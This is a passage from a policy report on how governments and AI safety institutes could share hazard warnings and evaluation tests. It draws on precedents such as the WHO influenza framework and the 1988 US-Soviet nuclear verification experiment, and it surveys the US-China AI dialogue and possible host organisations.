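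The main benefit would be speed, because officials would settle in advance who may read each kind of document and how to store it, rather than starting again with each alarming result. The core members could also write the less sensitive version of a warning together and agree to send it to the rest of the Network within, say, 48 hours. Without that agreement, the other six members could end up with less than they get now, because the most useful material would go to the core.

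A treaty like the 1958 nuclear agreement would not have prevented the White House from asking developers in September 2026 to keep new models from UK AISI. That agreement covers secrets that governments control, but private companies own the leading AI models. Developers would therefore have to agree to let each institute share its findings with the other three. The four governments could ask for this when they next renew their testing agreements.

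The core would also leave out the EU's AI Office, the only member with the legal power to demand access to a model, and Japan and Korea, which have their own security agreements with Washington. The four could admit others subject by subject. For instance, Japan might join the chemistry group without seeing anything from the elicitation group. Based on the condition Congress set in 1958, a fair rule for entry might be that a newcomer must bring its own tests or expertise.

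### Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples

A country with no leading AI developer may not qualify for such a core group, and could reasonably ask why it should contribute to a wider one. Health ministries had the same argument over sharing influenza samples.

Since 1952, national laboratories have sent influenza samples to a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. Specialist centres study the samples, and WHO uses their findings to recommend which strains the next vaccines should contain. For decades, manufacturers received the viruses free and sold most of the resulting vaccine to rich countries.

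In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO's laboratory network after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its permission. H5N1 had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Under WHO guidance from 2005, laboratories were supposed to ask the country of origin before passing samples outside the network. Indonesia probably could not have bought the vaccine in a pandemic.

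Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereignty over viruses found in the country. She relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises states' rights over their genetic resources. Critics replied that her refusal to share samples put everyone at risk, including Indonesians, because foreign laboratories could no longer check whether the virus was changing or whether planned vaccines would still work.

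The 2009 influenza pandemic supported Indonesia's complaint. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, and WHO had to rely on donations. It delivered about 78 million doses to 77 countries, but many of the doses arrived after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

After four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It puts the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing", and relies on two standard contracts and an annual payment:

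- The contract between laboratories inside the network allows samples to move freely among them. The laboratories agree not to seek patents on the samples.
- The contract with outside users requires each maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two commitments from a list of six. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO, reserve another 10% at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
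- Companies that use the network together pay half of its running costs. WHO set this at $28 million a year, and spends most of it on preparing poorer countries for a pandemic.

WHO has since signed contracts with most of the large influenza vaccine makers. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver on time or whether their governments would let them export the doses.

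The framework covers only physical samples. A company can now build a virus from its published genetic sequence, so it may never need a sample or have to sign the contract that comes with one.

### The annex to the Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend this bargain to other pathogens with pandemic potential. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them, and would donate at least half of that share. An annex is to set out the details of access to pathogens and their sequences.

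Governments gave themselves until May 2026 to write the annex. Early that year they still disagreed about whether users of sequence databases must identify themselves, what companies must do between emergencies, and how binding the contracts should be. The Agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. It is not yet in force, so no country has received a dose under it. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and its government would not press American manufacturers to join.

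### What a contributing institute could ask for

An institute that supplies tests or experts could negotiate terms before handing anything over. No such arrangement exists among institutes, and the exchanges below are suggestions.

| Contribution | What the contributor could ask in return |
|---|---|
| Test questions in its own languages | Scores for every model that anyone tests on them, with enough detail to check the marking |
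| Specialists' time | Training for its own staff and places for them in later joint tests |
| A laboratory and volunteers for an uplift study | A say in the design, and the full data |
| Warnings about a model popular in its country | Warnings about the same model from other institutes |
| Checks on local scientists who apply for access | Free or cheap use of hosted biological AI models |

Suppose Kenya's institute writes 100 harmless biology questions in Swahili and gives them to a shared pool. UK AISI runs them on an unreleased model and finds that the model's filter works much worse in Swahili than in English. Unless the pool's terms require wider sharing, UK AISI would tell the developer and might tell nobody else. In that case, Kenya would have funded the questions without learning anything about a model its citizens were about to use.

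The terms could be modelled on the influenza framework. One standard contract could cover exchange between institutes, so that they need not negotiate each time they share a question set. A second could cover developers that receive detailed results from the pool. Each developer might choose two commitments from a list: pre-release access for the contributing institutes, repairs in those institutes' languages by a set date, computing credits, a free safeguard filter, or training for specialists. Developers could also pay half the cost of running the pool.

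Institutes have less bargaining power than Indonesia had. A vaccine maker needed the Indonesian virus, but an AI developer can sell its product without seeing a Kenyan test, and may prefer to avoid the test. Another institute could also write similar questions. A country with many users has more influence over developers than one with a good laboratory. To gain bargaining power, contributors would have to act together, or their governments would have to make testing a condition of selling to the public sector.

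Institutes should not bargain over hazard reports, because withholding one leaves people exposed, while withholding a set of test questions slows research. When Indonesia refused to share samples of H5N1 bird flu, it had few other ways to get attention, and its refusal did lead to a better system. But for long periods the world knew less about a virus that was killing more than half of the people known to have caught it. Institutes could promise to send every warning free of charge and attach conditions only to tests, data and staff time.

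### Which safety work rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers what a state risks when it works on AI safety with a rival. The joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, or reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weapons or power grids. It might also give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

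Bucknall and colleagues apply these concerns to four areas of work.

| Area | Risk of advancing AI, generally or for the rival | Risk of revealing other secrets | Risk of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check a claim about a model or data centre | Low for most methods | Inspectors might learn about a site's hardware and security | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
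| Protocols: shared standards and good practice | Very low, because they record what both sides know | Low if the parties avoid sensitive subjects | Low, though a state may bend a standard to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Some, because such tools have many uses | Some, if they build on existing national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | High for elicitation techniques, low for most other work | High for weapons and cyberattacks, low for bias or false content | Joint tests may open up models and test systems |

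They judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

Tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons are risky for several reasons. Writers of these tests draw on sensitive knowledge of weapons. A good elicitation technique can also improve a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" once raised its scores on many tasks, and developers have since added the instruction to some models' system prompts. Finally, a state that wanted a model with dangerous abilities could use the test's numerical scores to measure its progress.

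This is a good reason to keep question sets and elicitation methods from rivals, but it does not rule out all contact about evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in joint research on why scores are unreliable, or in sharing general software such as Inspect. They also count protocols, including a common definition of an AI incident, among the easier subjects for cooperation. Two governments would need such a definition before either could promise to report incidents.

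The ranking is based on argument rather than a record of past leaks. None of the 22 researchers lists a Chinese institution, and China's government might have different concerns, such as tests that give the US government a reason to restrict Chinese models. The analysis also leaves out the specific benefits of work in each area. For example, a protocol that codifies common knowledge is safe to share partly because it teaches people little, while a warning about a biological capability is riskier to share but could prevent far more harm.

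### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

Bucknall and colleagues mention one precedent in which rivals measured something sensitive together. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years neither ratified the treaty. American officials doubted that distant earthquake sensors could measure Soviet explosions accurately, because explosions of the same size produce different signals in different rock. They preferred to run a cable down a hole near the explosion and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it. The Soviet government preferred the distant sensors, which did not require foreigners at its test site.

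The two governments tried both methods on real explosions. On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Each host also took its own measurements. The results helped negotiators write new rules for checking the limit in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

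The visitors came to measure the size of the explosion, but the hosts had good reason to hide the bomb's design, so the 1990 rules let a host attach devices that block signals unrelated to the size. Private scientists had started before governments did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up earthquake sensors near Semipalatinsk with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

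American and Chinese evaluators could rehearse in a similar way on harmless material. They might choose one open-weight model from each country and 200 questions about ordinary laboratory work. Each team would run the test in the other's country while the hosts ran it too, and the teams would then compare scores. Both sides would learn whether they could trust each other's measurements before anything important depended on them.

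The comparison is imperfect because explosions are easier to measure consistently than AI capabilities, and a treaty had already set the limit the two governments wanted to check. The experiment also came 14 years after the treaty, when relations were improving quickly, so good relations may have contributed as much to its success as the method did.

### A working group limited to public information

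Private organisations have again acted before governments. In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, announced their working group for people in China, the EU, the UK and the US who evaluate the biological capabilities of AI. SecureBio gives the group technical advice.

According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, participants may discuss only information that has already been lawfully published, and only in general terms. They may not share exact prompts, ways to bypass a safeguard, weaknesses of particular models or unpublished test questions, even with the names removed. Nobody may report who said what. NTI invites the members and does not publish a list of them.

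Restricting the group to public information has a legal advantage, because export controls largely exempt such information. The restriction also removes most of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe. But it also prevents the group from passing on a hazard report, lending a test set or confirming a secret finding. The group will not test or certify models either.

Evaluators do not always publish even basic settings such as reasoning effort. The group plans a common reporting template, a classification of evaluations and a research agenda. It also wants to study how capability scores relate to the results of uplift studies.

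Its most original plan is an interpretation exercise. Every participant receives the same finding, real or invented, and says what it would mean for a model's safeguards or release. For example, if a model outscored experts at fixing failed experiments, a Chinese evaluator might recommend release while a British one might recommend a stronger filter. The group would then try to find out whether the two read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or applied different thresholds. Governments would need this information before they could agree on what deserves a warning, and participants can provide it without revealing secrets.

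Outsiders cannot tell how much influence the group has because they do not know who belongs to it. The discussions could help prepare for official exchanges if the Chinese members advise their government, but may mainly lead to better papers if those members are academics with no such role.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The US and Chinese governments also talk directly. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The current series of talks began in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said the first round took place within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the round.

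After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, neither of which defines an incident. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

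By late November the dialogue had produced several statements of intent and few details. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Those could include tests for chemical and biological capabilities, though he did not mention them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

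Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about them or about when negotiations would start.

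Bessent also said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Before that round, Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

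The planned US-China channel seems to be meant for incidents, so a dangerous ability that a tester finds before it causes harm might not qualify. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to use it to report events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, said that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He suggested that existing AI safety institutions could supply the technical staff, which would give those institutions a direct role in the channel.

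Extending the channel to biological and chemical hazards would be worthwhile because companies in both countries release open-weight models. The eight-field hazard report would suit this purpose, and the sender would ask the recipient to speak to the developer.

Trust would still be a problem. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and said that America's lead was the best defence against them. A Chinese official who received an American warning about a Chinese model might see it as an attempt to damage a competitor. If the warning described harmless test questions that show the same weakness, Chinese evaluators could check the claim themselves.

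The channel may also fail when relations are bad. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore contact but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The title of a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, suggests one remedy: *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Regular test messages, like the IAEA's, would build that habit among staff. Staff might also find it easier to keep talking during a dispute if the contact is technical and routine.

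### Where a wider exchange could live

A wider exchange of warnings and tests would need someone to keep the contact list, store documents and settle disputes. Four existing bodies could do part of this work, or governments could create a new one.

| Host | Members | Handling of secrets | Relevant expertise | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten, without China | No common rules | Testing AI models | Voluntary, on measurement and evaluation |
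| OPCW | 193 states | Treaty rules, with graded markings | Chemistry and chemical weapons | Chemical disarmament |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost 190 states | Very little machinery | Diplomats, and experts whom states send | Biological disarmament |
| WHO | More than 190 states, without the US | Restricted notices between health authorities | Disease outbreaks and laboratories | Public health |
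| A new body | For its founders to decide | For its founders to decide | It would have to recruit | Whatever its founders agree |

The Network is the only existing candidate whose members test AI models as their main work. They have already run joint tests and could start with a list of contacts and a common form. But the Network has no secretariat of its own and no power over its members. It also could not warn China, which produces many of the leading open-weight models, because China is not a member. The Network could invite China to receive certain notices without making it a member.

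The OPCW has long experience handling confidential information. Its inspectors visit chemical plants and weapons sites, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on how they must protect what they learn. The organisation also has chemists, a modern laboratory and a system for testing other laboratories. It held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and in 2025 its Scientific Advisory Board set up a temporary working group on the subject.

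The OPCW's expertise is limited to chemistry and a few toxins, and it has far less experience with AI than the institutes do. Its members include states that accuse one another of using chemical weapons, so few governments would want to give it a dangerous test set. It is also a target for spies. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had tried to break into the OPCW's computer network. A more suitable first task would be an exercise in which institutes test models on harmless chemistry and the OPCW's experts judge the answers.

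The Biological Weapons Convention covers the subject that worries evaluators most, and China, Russia and the United States all belong to it, but it has no inspectors and only a few support staff. Governments have tried to strengthen it since 2022 but have repeatedly failed to agree. One proposal would create a body to review scientific advances. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system, but he gave no details of how the system would work.

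The Convention's members decide by consensus, which makes new tasks hard to approve. If each of 189 states had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass 15% of the time. A group of ten under the same rule would approve it 90% of the time. States could still use the Convention to agree that certain findings deserve a warning, and leave another organization to issue the warnings.

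WHO has the best system for urgent messages. Under the International Health Regulations, every member keeps a contact point available around the clock and, within 24 hours of assessing an event, must report it if it could become an international health emergency. This would be useful if somebody had already released a pathogen. But WHO knows little about testing language models, and a warning about a chatbot would go to health officials who have no authority over its developer. The largest gap is that the United States does not take part.

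A new body could have the right members, staff and powers from the start, but it would take years to set up. The IAEA was established in July 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention before states signed it in 1993, and it took effect only in 1997. Today's frontier models would be long obsolete by the time such a body was running. Its founders would also have to choose between a membership small enough to keep secrets and one large enough to warn everybody.

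Governments could divide the work among several groups. The Network could run the contact list and circulate hazard reports now, since its members already know one another and need no treaty. A core group with security clearance could keep the dangerous evidence, and the OPCW could run exercises on harmless chemistry. The US–China channel could carry a short version of any warning about an open-weight model. Someone would have to make sure warnings pass between these groups. The Network Coordinator, currently the UK, is the most practical choice, provided that it can send warnings without waiting for US permission.
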